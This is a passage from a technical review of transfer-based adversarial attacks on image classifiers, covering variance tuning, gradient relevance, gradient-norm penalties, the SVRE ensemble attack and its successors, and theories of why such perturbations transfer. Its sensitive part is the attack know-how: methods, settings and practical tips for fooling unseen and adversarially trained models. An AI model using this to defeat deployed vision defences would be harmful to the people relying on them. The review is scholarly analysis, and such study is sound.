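In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), Ge, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times on another set of 1,000 images. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, success rates averaged 51.0% for MI-FGSM and 74.8% for VMI-FGSM, a gain of 24 points compared with 28 in 2021. From ResNet-101 to the adversarially trained Inception v3 (ens3), both rates were lower than in 2021, at 18.7% for MI-FGSM and 35.9% for VMI-FGSM. The standard deviation across runs was below one point for VMI-FGSM, so random sampling of neighbours can't account for gains of this size.

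### Neighbourhood size and number of neighbours

Wang and He varied $\beta$ and $N$ on Inception v3. With $\beta = 0$, every neighbour is the image itself, so the correction is zero and the method becomes MI-FGSM. A neighbourhood of a fifth of the bound, or 3.2 units, improved transfer markedly. Success peaked at $\beta = 1.5$ on normally trained targets but was still rising there on adversarially trained ones, so the choice of 1.5 is a compromise.

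Success rose substantially between no neighbours and 20, then slowly beyond 20. Wang and He chose both $N$ and $\beta$ using the same six targets that appear in their main results, which may inflate those results. The effect is probably small for $N$, since success changed little above 20, but it is harder to judge for $\beta$.

### Smaller gains on top of input transformations

Combining DI, TI and SI already makes a strong attack, because every step then resizes the image, smooths the gradient and averages over five scaled copies. Wang and He added variance tuning to that combination:

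| Surrogate and target | Gain of VMI-FGSM over MI-FGSM without transformations | MI-FGSM with all three | VMI-FGSM with all three | Gain with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 28.1 points | 85.4% | 88.6% | 3.2 points |
| ResNet-101 to Inception v3 | 17.0 | 86.5% | 86.9% | 0.4 |
| ResNet-101 to Inception v3 (ens3) | 21.3 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| Inception v3 to Inception v3 (ens3) | 19.7 | 64.1% | 78.6% | 14.5 |
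| Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 11.3 | 45.2% | 64.7% | 19.5 |

With the transformations, variance tuning's gain on normally trained targets fell from 17–28 points to 0.4–6.9. Those targets had little room left for improvement. But on the hardest target (last row), variance tuning helped more with the transformations than without them.

MI-FGSM with the three transformations also beat VMI-FGSM without them on all 24 pairs, using about a quarter of the gradient evaluations. An attacker with limited compute would therefore add the transformations before variance tuning.

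Wang and He also tested nine defences, such as denoisers, image compression and random resizing, with Inception v3 as the only surrogate. With the transformations in place, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's average from 56.5% to 69.6% and NI-FGSM's from 52.8% to 70.0%. These averages come from the results table and match its rows, but the paper's text gives 66.5% and 67.0% for the tuned attacks. For MI-FGSM, the gain ranged from 5.9 points against ComDefend, a compression defence, to 20.2 against random resizing and padding.

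### Gradient relevance: weighting the current neighbourhood

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, object that a correction from the previous step can't accurately describe the loss around the current image. Their attack, GRA, samples neighbours of the current image and mixes their average gradient $\bar G$ with the image's own gradient $G$:

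$$s\,G + (1-s)\,\bar G,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two. If they point the same way, the image's own gradient needs no correction and gets all the weight. If the similarity is only 0.1, the average gets 90% of the weight and GRA is close to plain averaging.

GRA also changes the step size. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of the pixels were still changing direction near the end of an MI-FGSM attack. So they multiply a pixel's step by 0.94 each time its momentum changes sign, so that the pixel can settle nearer the best value instead of jumping back and forth across it.

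With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, GRA reached 87.1% on Inception v3 and 72.3% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 (ens3), compared with 75.1% and 45.2% for VMI-FGSM. The VMI-FGSM figures come from Wang and He's paper, so the comparison assumes the images and models matched. GRA also sampled from a much wider neighbourhood, 3.5 times the bound, and the results don't separate the effect of that width from that of using current neighbours.

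GRA's advantage over VNI-FGSM doesn't depend on taking more samples. When attacks were transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, GRA had a 78.1% success rate with five neighbours, slightly higher than VNI-FGSM's 76.5% with 20.

### Penalising large gradients

Ge and colleagues look for adversarial examples in flat regions, where the loss is high and changes little nearby. Their attack, PGN (penalizing gradient norm), picks random neighbours $x'$ and tries to maximise

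$$J(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_x J(x', y)\|_2.$$

Differentiating the penalty exactly requires second derivatives. PGN estimates their effect with a second ordinary gradient. It computes the gradient $g'$ at the neighbour, takes a short step against it, computes the gradient $g^*$ there and uses

$$(1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, this is the average of the two. In one dimension, suppose the slope is 1.0 at the neighbour and 0.4 a step further down. The loss gets steeper on the way up, and PGN reduces the slope to 0.7. If the slope further down is 1.6, the loss levels off on the way up, and PGN increases the slope to 1.3. The attack then averages the results over 20 neighbours, taken from a neighbourhood 3 times the bound, and adds momentum.

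In a test that added the penalty to I-FGSM on Inception v3, the estimate worked almost as well as exact second derivatives. The success rate on Inception v4 rose from 27.8% to 37.9% with the second-gradient estimate and to 39.2% with exact second derivatives.

The published algorithm divides the short step by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a 299 by 299 colour image, this would move each pixel value by an average of about six millionths of a unit, so the two gradients would be practically identical and $\delta$ would hardly matter. But Ge and colleagues found that transfer depended on $\delta$ and was best at 0.5, so their experiments probably used a longer step than the published algorithm specifies.

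In a ten-run comparison, PGN had a higher success rate than VMI-FGSM both from Inception v3 to Inception v4 (90.6% against 74.8%) and from ResNet-101 to Inception v3 (ens3) (63.1% against 35.9%). It took nearly twice as many gradient evaluations because it needs two gradients per neighbour.

### Choosing neighbours less randomly

Niu and colleagues keep the simple average but change where the neighbours lie. Their gradient-guided sampling (GGS) places each new neighbour by moving from the current image in the direction given by the sign of the previous neighbour's gradient, with a random distance for each pixel. Most of the sampled points therefore lie in the direction of increasing loss, whereas independent noise scatters them on all sides of the image.

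On the eight unseen models, the average was 63.7% with independent noise and 79.9% with GGS. It was only 58.8% when the direction was set from the sum of all earlier neighbours' gradients. Niu and colleagues attribute this drop to the influence of the first few samples, which keeps later ones from covering other directions.

GRA averaged 70.5% on the same models and PGN 73.8%. Plain averaging reached 63.7% and VMI-FGSM 48.1%, so much of GRA and PGN's lead over variance tuning may come simply from averaging around the current image. Adding GGS raised GRA's average from 73.4% to 78.7% and PGN's from 76.5% to 83.2%, where these averages include the surrogate.

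Niu and colleagues' averages for targeted attacks include results on the surrogate itself, which makes the difference between GGS and VMI-FGSM look smaller. Without those results, attacks from ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 8.5% with GGS and 0.5% with VMI-FGSM.

Other attacks from 2025 also use gradients beyond the one at the current image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) combines the gradient at the image with gradients at three neighbours. The combined gradient can change sign late in the attack and start to lower the loss, so the final version follows the directions that raise the loss at the neighbours. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) builds a flatness term from the current gradient and a reference that combines the directions of all earlier gradients. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025)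 shifts the perturbation by a few pixels in several ways and uses the gradients at the resulting images.

### The successors in one benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran many of these attacks from ResNet-50 in their 2026 benchmark, using the same bound and number of steps. The averages cover 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences.

| Attack | Source of the gradient at each step | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average | Lead over VMI-FGSM |
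|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | The current image | 14.5% | 38.3% | −14.4 points |
| VMI-FGSM | The current image, corrected from the previous neighbourhood | 31.9% | 52.7% | – |
| EMI-FGSM | Points on a line along the previous average gradient | 25.2% | 54.7% | 2.0 |
| GRA | The current image and its neighbours, weighted by similarity | 46.3% | 67.9% | 15.2 |
| FGSRA | The current image and neighbours that differ in their spatial frequencies | 45.7% | 68.8% | 16.1 |
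| PGN | Neighbours, with a penalty on large gradients | 50.1% | 70.6% | 17.9 |
| MEF | Neighbourhoods where the loss is low | 68.4% | 77.5% | 24.8 |

MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), did best. It approximates the neighbourhoods where the attack is weakest and raises the loss there. It saves computation by reusing gradients from the main attack to search for those neighbourhoods.

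Newer attacks were not always better. AI-FGTM, which adapts the step size with Adam, a common training algorithm, averaged 36.3%. Wang and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons. AI-FGTM computes only one gradient per step, so its lower score than VMI-FGSM is unsurprising, but it also scored lower than MI-FGSM, which computes only one too.

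## Reducing disagreement between the gradients of several surrogates

Variance tuning corrects the gradient of a single surrogate. An attacker with several surrogates has another problem, because the same image has a different gradient on each. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found very little similarity between the signs of several networks' gradients on one image.

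They argue that the usual ensemble attack overfits the ensemble because it averages the surrogates' outputs without accounting for the disagreement between their gradients. Their alternative, the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), uses a correction taken from SVRG, the training method that also inspired variance tuning.

### How SVRG corrects a cheap gradient

Training usually means minimising an average loss over $n$ examples,

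$$P(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\psi_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The exact gradient takes $n$ gradient evaluations per step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly drawn example instead. Its gradient is right on average, but a single draw can be far off. The draws still scatter near the best weights, so SGD has to take smaller and smaller steps to settle there.

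Johnson and Zhang (2013), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, proposed SVRG to reduce this scatter. The method stores a snapshot $\tilde w$ of the weights, called the anchor here, and computes the exact gradient $\nabla P(\tilde w)$ once. For the next $m$ steps it draws an example $i$ and uses

$$\nabla\psi_i(w) - \nabla\psi_i(\tilde w) + \nabla P(\tilde w).$$

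The first two terms give the change in that example's gradient since the snapshot. Their average over all examples is $\nabla P(w) - \nabla P(\tilde w)$, so the whole expression averages $\nabla P(w)$ and the estimate is unbiased. When $w$ is near $\tilde w$, the first two terms almost cancel, so the estimate hardly depends on which example the method draws.

Johnson and Zhang proved that SVRG approaches the minimum at a geometric rate with a constant step size if each $\psi_i$ is smooth and convex and $P$ is strongly convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so for networks the proof applies at most in a region around a minimum where the loss meets these conditions.

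### The outer and inner loops of SVRE

SVRE replaces the training examples with $K$ surrogate models and the weights with the pixels of the image. Let $J_k$ be the loss of surrogate $k$. One outer step runs as follows:

1. Compute the ensemble gradient $g^{ens}_t$ at the current image $x^*_t$, which serves as the anchor.
2. Make an inner copy $\tilde x_0 = x^*_t$ and set the inner momentum $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
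3. Repeat $M$ times: draw a surrogate $k$ at random, compute the corrected gradient
$$\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m, y) - \nabla_x J_k(x^*_t, y) + g^{ens}_t,$$
add it to the inner momentum and move the inner image by $\beta$ along the sign of the total.
4. Add the final inner momentum to the outer momentum, move $x^*_t$ by $\alpha$ along the sign of that total, and discard the inner image.

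Xiong and colleagues ran ten outer steps with a bound of 16 and $\alpha = \beta = 1.6$. They set both momentum decay factors to 1 and the number of inner steps, $M$, to four times the number of surrogates, which gives 16 inner steps for four surrogates.

SVRG continues from weights reached in the inner loop, whereas SVRE returns to the anchor and keeps only the sum of the $M$ corrected gradients. Without the bound, a pixel that moved the same way in all 16 inner steps would travel 25.6 units, but the outer step then moves it by only 1.6. SVRE therefore also uses gradients from far ahead of the current image, which could improve transfer even without the correction.

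### An example with three surrogates

In an example with one pixel and three surrogates, A, B and C, the surrogates' gradients at the anchor are 0.9, −0.6 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. The table compares each surrogate's own gradient with the corrected gradient at three points in the inner loop.

| Surrogate | At the anchor | Corrected | After one inner step | Corrected | Far from the anchor | Corrected |
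|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At the first inner step, the inner image is still the anchor, so the surrogate's two gradients cancel and the corrected gradient is 0.2 whichever surrogate the attack draws. After one step, the corrected gradients differ but are all positive, whereas B's own gradient would move the pixel in the wrong direction.

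Far from the anchor, the correction increases the disagreement between surrogates. Their own gradients range from −0.2 to 0.5, but the corrected ones range from −0.9 to 1.3. Subtracting the old gradients reduces the spread only while they still resemble the current ones, specifically when the covariance between the two across surrogates exceeds half the variance at the anchor. This condition holds for SVRG near the end of training, when the weights and the snapshot approach the same point. It isn't guaranteed for SVRE, because the inner image may move across much of the allowed region.

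SVRG also has much more reason than SVRE to use single items, because an exact gradient over thousands of training examples takes thousands of gradient evaluations. With four surrogates, it takes four, compared with two for a corrected gradient. An attack could therefore use the exact ensemble gradient at every inner point, eliminating the scatter for about twice the evaluations. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this version, which would have separated the effect of the correction from that of the inner loop.

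### Whether the estimate is unbiased

Xiong and colleagues call the corrected gradient an unbiased estimate of the ensemble gradient at the inner image. Write $\bar g(x)$ for the mean of the surrogates' individual gradients at $x$. Averaged over the random draw, the corrected gradient is

$$\bar g(\tilde x_m) + \big[g^{ens}_t - \bar g(x^*_t)\big].$$

If the ensemble averages losses, $g^{ens}_t$ equals $\bar g(x^*_t)$. The bracket is then zero and the claim holds.

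But the experiments average logits. The loss of the averaged logits differs from the average of the losses, and its gradient can have the opposite sign. Suppose there are two classes and two surrogates, and define a surrogate's margin as its logit for the true class minus its logit for the wrong class. Surrogate A's margin is 4 and B's is −2, so B already misclassifies the image. Raising a pixel by one unit lowers A's margin by 1 and raises B's by 0.5. The gradients of the two losses are then about 0.02 and −0.44, with a mean of −0.21, so an attack on the averaged losses lowers the pixel. The averaged logits have a margin of 1, which falls by 0.25 per unit. The gradient of their loss is about 0.07, so an attack on the averaged logits raises the pixel.

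With averaged logits, the bracket is generally not zero. The first inner step still returns the ensemble gradient exactly, but later steps reuse the difference measured at the anchor, even though that difference changes as the image moves. The estimate is therefore biased for both the mean gradient and the gradient of the averaged logits. This bias doesn't undermine the measured success rates, but unbiasedness can't explain them.

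The printed algorithm raises another difficulty. It computes

$$g^{ens}_t = \frac{1}{K}\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y),$$

although the paper has already given each surrogate a weight of $1/K$ inside $J$. Taken literally, this divides by $K$ twice. In the example with three surrogates, the anchor's contribution would fall from 0.2 to 0.07. After one inner step, the corrected gradients would average 0.17 instead of 0.3, and A's would turn negative.

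The factor is correct if $J$ stands for an unweighted sum of losses, so it may be only a slip in notation. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restates SVRE with the condition that the individual gradients average to the ensemble gradient, so dividing a second time would be wrong.

### Success rates of SVRE

Xiong and colleagues used 1,000 images and four normally trained surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet, which is labelled ResNet-152 in the text but ResNet-101 in the results tables. In the hold-out tests, they attacked three of these networks and tested the examples on the fourth. In the other tests, they attacked all four. The table gives average success rates for the plain ensemble and for SVRE, which they ran five times.

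| Base attack | Held-out network, plain | Held-out network, SVRE | Three adversarially trained networks, plain | Three adversarially trained networks, SVRE | Nine other defences, plain | Nine other defences, SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.83% | 79.02% | 22.43% | 34.05% | 29.39% | 40.40% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.13% | 93.59% | 44.03% | 54.21% | 48.78% | 56.03% |
| TI | 85.98% | 91.33% | 67.10% | 84.40% | 64.16% | 77.36% |
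| TI and DI | 93.28% | 96.14% | 83.10% | 93.02% | 76.99% | 86.12% |
| SI, TI and DI | 97.08% | 98.35% | 94.37% | 97.38% | 89.82% | 93.59% |

SVRE raised the average in every case. The 16-point gain over I-FGSM on held-out networks overstates its benefit, because the I-FGSM version of SVRE also accumulates gradients in its inner loop, which gives it a form of momentum that plain I-FGSM lacks. The plain ensemble with momentum reached 84.13%, higher than this version of SVRE.

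On held-out networks, the gain shrank to 1.3 points when the base attack included all three input transformations, because little room for improvement remained. On adversarially trained networks, the gain was largest with TI, at 17.3 points.

SVRE's gain varied widely across the nine defences. With momentum, it added 13.2 points against JPEG compression but only 2.8 against the denoiser HGD and 1.2 against NRP, which also cleans the image. With all three transformations, the gain against NRP rose to 8.6 points.

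Adding surrogates can raise the success rate more than correcting their gradients does. Xiong and colleagues also combined Admix, which blends small portions of other pictures into the image, with TI and DI. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, this attack fooled the adversarially trained networks 74.3% of the time on average. The plain ensemble of four surrogates raised the average to 95.5%, and SVRE raised it further to 97.9%.

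With four surrogates, SVRE takes nine times as many gradient evaluations as the plain ensemble, but giving the plain ensemble extra steps did not make it as effective as SVRE.

### The number and size of the inner steps

Xiong and colleagues varied the number of inner steps $M$ from 0 to 32 with four surrogates. Success against the adversarially trained networks peaked at about 16, or four draws per surrogate on average. They suggest that too few or too many inner steps make the example overfit the current model. The growing scatter far from the anchor may also contribute to the decline after 16.

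The plain ensemble attack corresponds to $M = 1$, where the only corrected gradient is the ensemble gradient. The paper instead treats $M = 0$ as the plain ensemble attack, but in the printed algorithm that setting would keep the inner momentum at zero, so the image would never change.

The best inner step size differed between base attacks. Xiong and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 25.6 but used $\beta = 1.6$, equal to the outer step, for every attack, so tuning it for each attack could improve some of the reported SVRE results. Their choice of $M$ may instead have inflated the results, because they examined $M$ on the same three adversarially trained networks that appear in the main results.

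### Unequal weights and aligned gradients

SVRE draws every surrogate with equal probability, whereas AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), gives more weight to surrogates whose examples fool the others. To measure this, it uses each surrogate's gradient to make a trial example and tests that example on the other surrogates. AdaEA then filters out the parts of the combined gradient on which the surrogates disagree.

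The common weakness attack (CWA), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), looks for an image that exploits a weakness the surrogates share. One part of the attack favours flat regions of the loss, and another favours images where the surrogates' gradients have a high cosine similarity. SVRE instead corrects the gradients it computes during the search.

Two papers from 2025 continue this line of work. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* builds a common direction from the surrogates' gradients and adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* uses Grad-CAM to map the image regions on which each surrogate's prediction depends. It enlarges these maps to the size of the image because the surrogates' internal feature maps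 have different sizes.

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report high success rates for AdaEA, SVRE and CWA, and attribute them to weights that change with gradient statistics. That explanation fits AdaEA but not SVRE, whose weights are fixed.

### SMER and the case for leaving gradients different

Tang and colleagues argue that forcing the surrogates' gradients to agree discards useful differences, especially when the target has a different architecture. Their attack, SMER, keeps SVRE's inner loop but removes the anchor and the correction. Each inner step follows the gradient of one surrogate, and the attack visits the surrogates in random order so that none is skipped. SMER also adjusts the surrogates' weights at every inner step to raise the loss of the whole ensemble, which Tang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning.

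The experiments used four ensemble attacks with two convolutional surrogates (ResNet-18 and Inception v3) and two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T). The averages cover five convolutional and six transformer targets.

| Base attack | Targets | Plain ensemble | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Convolutional | 61.7% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| I-FGSM | Transformer | 55.8% | 49.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
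| MI-FGSM | Convolutional | 81.8% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Transformer | 78.5% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| TI | Convolutional | 65.9% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| TI | Transformer | 46.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| TI and DI | Convolutional | 73.0% | 82.0% | 75.4% | 95.3% |
| TI and DI | Transformer | 45.7% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 84.6% |

SVRE did worse than the plain ensemble on transformers with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which supports the argument about architecture, but with TI it did better on the same targets. When Tang and colleagues used only convolutional surrogates against three transformers designed for robustness, SVRE beat the plain ensemble by 6 to 14 points with all four base attacks. A change of architecture therefore isn't enough by itself to make SVRE worse than the plain ensemble.

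AdaEA's results were even less consistent. With four convolutional surrogates and momentum, it averaged 37.0% on the adversarially trained networks, compared with 44.0% for the plain ensemble, 54.2% for SVRE and 62.1% for SMER. The figures for the plain ensemble and SVRE match those of Xiong and colleagues after rounding, so Tang and colleagues probably copied them. The attacks with TI may not be strictly comparable, because Xiong and colleagues smoothed the gradient with a 7-by-7 kernel, while Tang and colleagues report using a 5-by-5 one.

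SMER's advantage was especially large in targeted attacks. With TI and DI, it averaged 27.3% on the adversarially trained networks, against 5.1% for SVRE and 2.3% for the plain ensemble.

These results cast doubt on variance reduction as the main source of SVRE's gains, since SMER did better without it. They aren't conclusive, because SMER also changes the ensemble weights and rescales each gradient before accumulating it. Tang and colleagues found that the reweighting and the single-surrogate steps each raised success, but they didn't test SVRE's inner loop without the variance-reduction correction.

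Tang and colleagues measured how far each attack's gradient was from the ensemble average, using the reciprocal of the cosine similarity. The discrepancy kept rising under SVRE and AdaEA, although both aim to reduce disagreement. They attribute this to the difficulty of converging within the perturbation bound in so few steps. SMER's discrepancy fell at first and then rose far more steeply.

### Changing the set of surrogates

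Other attacks change the surrogate models instead of adjusting their gradients. Ghost Networks, which Wang and colleagues review, makes many variants of one surrogate by randomly dropping features and perturbing its skip connections, so the attacker needs no additional trained models. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) modifies each vision transformer in an ensemble before combining them, because the original models may not be the best surrogates.

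*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) separates the number of surrogates used in one iteration from the number used over the whole attack. Its method, SEA, might choose four models from a pool of 20 for one iteration and a different four for the next, so the computation per iteration stays fixed while the whole attack draws on more models. The paper reports that SEA with these settings achieves 8.5% higher transferability than existing attacks at the same efficiency.

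Theoretical work also supports using diverse surrogates. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* splits the transfer error into a constant, a term for how vulnerable the surrogates are to the example and a term for their diversity. It recommends using more surrogates, making them more diverse and choosing simpler ones if the attack overfits, and supports this with experiments on 54 models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) recommends diversity both between groups of surrogates, such as normally and adversarially trained models, and within each group.

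An attacker could follow this advice by assembling a varied ensemble and still apply SVRE to it, because SVRE corrects the gradients of whatever models it receives. However, the results on transformers suggest first comparing SVRE with the plain ensemble on a held-out model.

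## Explanations of why these gradients transfer better

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why these gradients transfer better. Skip connections may carry features that many networks share. Averaging may remove noise that is specific to one network. The attacks may make the perturbed pixels depend less on one another, or they may move the image into a flatter region of the loss.

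All four explanations fit the published success rates, so we can't choose between them from those rates alone. A causal test would change only the factor in question, such as the noise in the gradient, and keep the rest of the attack the same, but few published tests do this.

### Shared low-level features

Early layers of an image classifier respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger structures tied to particular classes. A shortcut carries the early features forward unchanged. Dongxian Wu and colleagues, who introduced SGM, believe shortcuts therefore expose extra low-level information, which transfers better between networks. They did not measure which features their perturbations changed.

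The ResNet-18 experiment tests part of this claim causally. It changed only the gradient's route through the last three blocks and kept the surrogate, images, bound and target the same, so the change of route must have caused the rise in transfer. But skipping two modules also shortens the path and removes any noise that those modules add to the gradient, so the experiment can't show that low-level features were the reason.

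Two other results fit the explanation less well. Decay also improved transfer from Inception v3, which has no shortcuts, so the benefit may come from short paths in general. SGM also made single-step attacks more successful on the surrogate itself, which features shared with other networks would not explain.

FGSM's success on its own surrogate fell as the perturbation bound grew from 4 to 16, and SGM helped most in that range. Dongxian Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary gradient becomes unreliable over such a long step, and that low-level information is more reliable. A less noisy gradient would have the same effect.

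Yisen Wang and colleagues offer a different argument in the extended version of the SGM paper. Classifiers often fail on images unlike their training data, so a perturbation that makes an image less typical of its class should fool many of them. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the distribution of images in class $y$, and $d$ the attack's gradient scaled to length 1. The attack's alignment with the direction away from the data is then

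$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[d \cdot \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big].$$

The printed definition omits the minus sign, although the surrounding text describes movement away from the data. Yisen Wang and colleagues prove that for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, SGM's alignment is at least as high as the ordinary gradient's.

The proof covers a classifier with two inputs and a single residual block, attacked in one step. It uses a hinge loss, which penalises the true class's output for falling below 1, and it limits the first and second derivatives of the residual module. It doesn't establish which $\gamma$ works, and because it covers only one block, it doesn't show what happens to paths through many modules. Yisen Wang and colleagues describe it as one explanation for a specific setting.

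### Noise in the surrogate's gradient

Lei Wu and colleagues, who introduced the variance-reduced attack, assume that accurate classifiers must draw broadly similar boundaries between classes. They hypothesise that each network's gradient also fluctuates from point to point in ways that other networks don't share, a pattern researchers call shattered gradients. Some defences distort a network's gradient so much that attacks can't follow it, and Wu and colleagues suggest that normally trained networks have a mild form of the same problem.

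If this explanation is right, the averaged gradient should be closer to the target model's gradient than the ordinary gradient is, and it was in the cosine-similarity test. That result is only a correlation, because the test did not involve moving an image along either gradient.

Their decision-boundary plot comes closer to a causal test. They moved an image along the averaged part of ResNet-34's gradient and along the remainder, scaling both directions to length 1 so that distances were comparable. Only movement along the averaged part changed DenseNet-121's prediction. This directly supports the noise explanation, but the plot covers one image and one pair of networks.

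Lei Wu and colleagues also argue that similarity between networks can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. Their five-step attack succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG13 but only 15.9% in the other direction. A noisier gradient on VGG13 could cause this difference, but DenseNet-121 could also be harder to fool.

### Interactions between perturbed regions

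Xin Wang and colleagues, who compared gradient averaging with SGM over 100 steps, explain transfer with a measure from game theory. They divide the perturbation into a 16 by 16 grid of regions and treat each region as a player. For any set $S$ of regions, $v(S)$ is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score when only the regions in $S$ are perturbed.

Suppose that perturbing either of two regions alone raises $v$ by 1, and perturbing both raises it by 5. Their interaction is $5 - 1 - 1 = 3$. A positive interaction means that the regions achieve more together than separately, and a negative one means that they get in each other's way. When there are other regions, the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is an average over which of the others are present:

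$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big],$$

with every size of $S$ equally likely. There are far too many sets to compute this for one pair among 256 regions, but the average over all pairs has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all $n$ regions. With 256 regions, this takes 514 forward passes per image.

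Xin Wang and colleagues regard strong cooperation between regions as a sign that the perturbation has overfitted the surrogate, so they expect perturbations with smaller interactions to transfer better.

#### What the proofs cover

For small perturbations, the interaction between pixels $i$ and $j$ is approximately $\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and $H_{ij}$ measures how the gradient at one pixel changes when the other pixel's value changes. Interactions are therefore large when the perturbation points in directions where the loss curves strongly upwards.

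Multi-step attacks favour those directions. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, taking $m$ steps of size $\alpha$ multiplies the original gradient by

$$\frac{(1+\alpha\lambda)^m - 1}{\lambda},$$

whereas one step of the same total size multiplies it by $\alpha m$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 10$, the single step gives 1 in every direction. The ten steps give 1.59 where the curvature is 1 but still about 1 where it is close to zero.

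Xin Wang and colleagues prove that averaging over Gaussian noise gives interactions no larger, on average over images, than those of the plain multi-step attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended this approach to twelve attacks, including the variance-reduced attack and momentum. Their proofs rest on four assumptions:

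- The loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the true class.
- A quadratic approximates the loss well enough.
- The perturbation does not significantly change which ReLUs are on.
- The attack follows the gradient itself, without the sign or clipping steps.

These assumptions exclude much of what averaging is supposed to fix. If the loss were exactly quadratic across the whole noisy neighbourhood, the noise would cancel and the averaged gradient would equal the ordinary one. Averaging can therefore reduce interactions only if the curvature differs between noisy copies. ReLU switching, which the third assumption limits, is a major source of these differences.

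SGM has no comparable proof. Xin Wang and colleagues liken it to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and cite a proof that dropout reduces interactions. But SGM multiplies gradients by a fixed factor during an attack on an already trained network, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it. Zhang and colleagues list SGM among earlier methods but leave it out of the twelve.

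Explaining why small interactions would improve transfer requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single-step perturbation has smaller interactions when the surrogate's scores for the wrong classes are more balanced. They then assume that networks recognise similar patterns for a given class but usually disagree about the second most likely class.

If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack pushes the picture towards "dog", which may have little effect on a target that ranks "horse" second. With balanced scores, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", which should work on both networks.

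#### Measured interactions

Xin Wang and colleagues also measured the average interaction in perturbations from three attacks:

| Surrogate | PGD | SGM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | −0.012 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.270 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.395 | 0.242 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.137 |

Both attacks greatly reduced interactions on every surrogate, but SGM's were smaller on the ResNets and averaging's were smaller on the DenseNets. If interactions determined transfer, each attack should have done better than the other on the surrogates where its interactions were smaller. This was true for most targets with three of the surrogates. With ResNet-152, however, SGM and averaging had almost the same average success rate on six targets (72.3% and 72.5%), although SGM's interactions were much smaller.

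In a separate experiment, Xin Wang and colleagues varied the attack's settings while holding the size of the perturbation fixed. They transferred examples from two ResNets to two DenseNets, and from the DenseNets to the ResNets. For each pair, perturbations with larger interactions had less effect on the target. Zhang and colleagues report the same experiment with 50 images. The experiment shows only a correlation, because the settings may also have changed other properties of the perturbation.

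One of the original reasons for the hypothesis is also doubtful. Xin Wang and colleagues argued that multi-step attacks have larger interactions than single-step ones and transfer less well. But Lei Wu and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred better for most of their model pairs, so larger interactions don't always go with worse transfer.

#### Penalising interactions directly

The most direct test adds a penalty on interactions to the attack, which then maximises

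$$J(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}].$$

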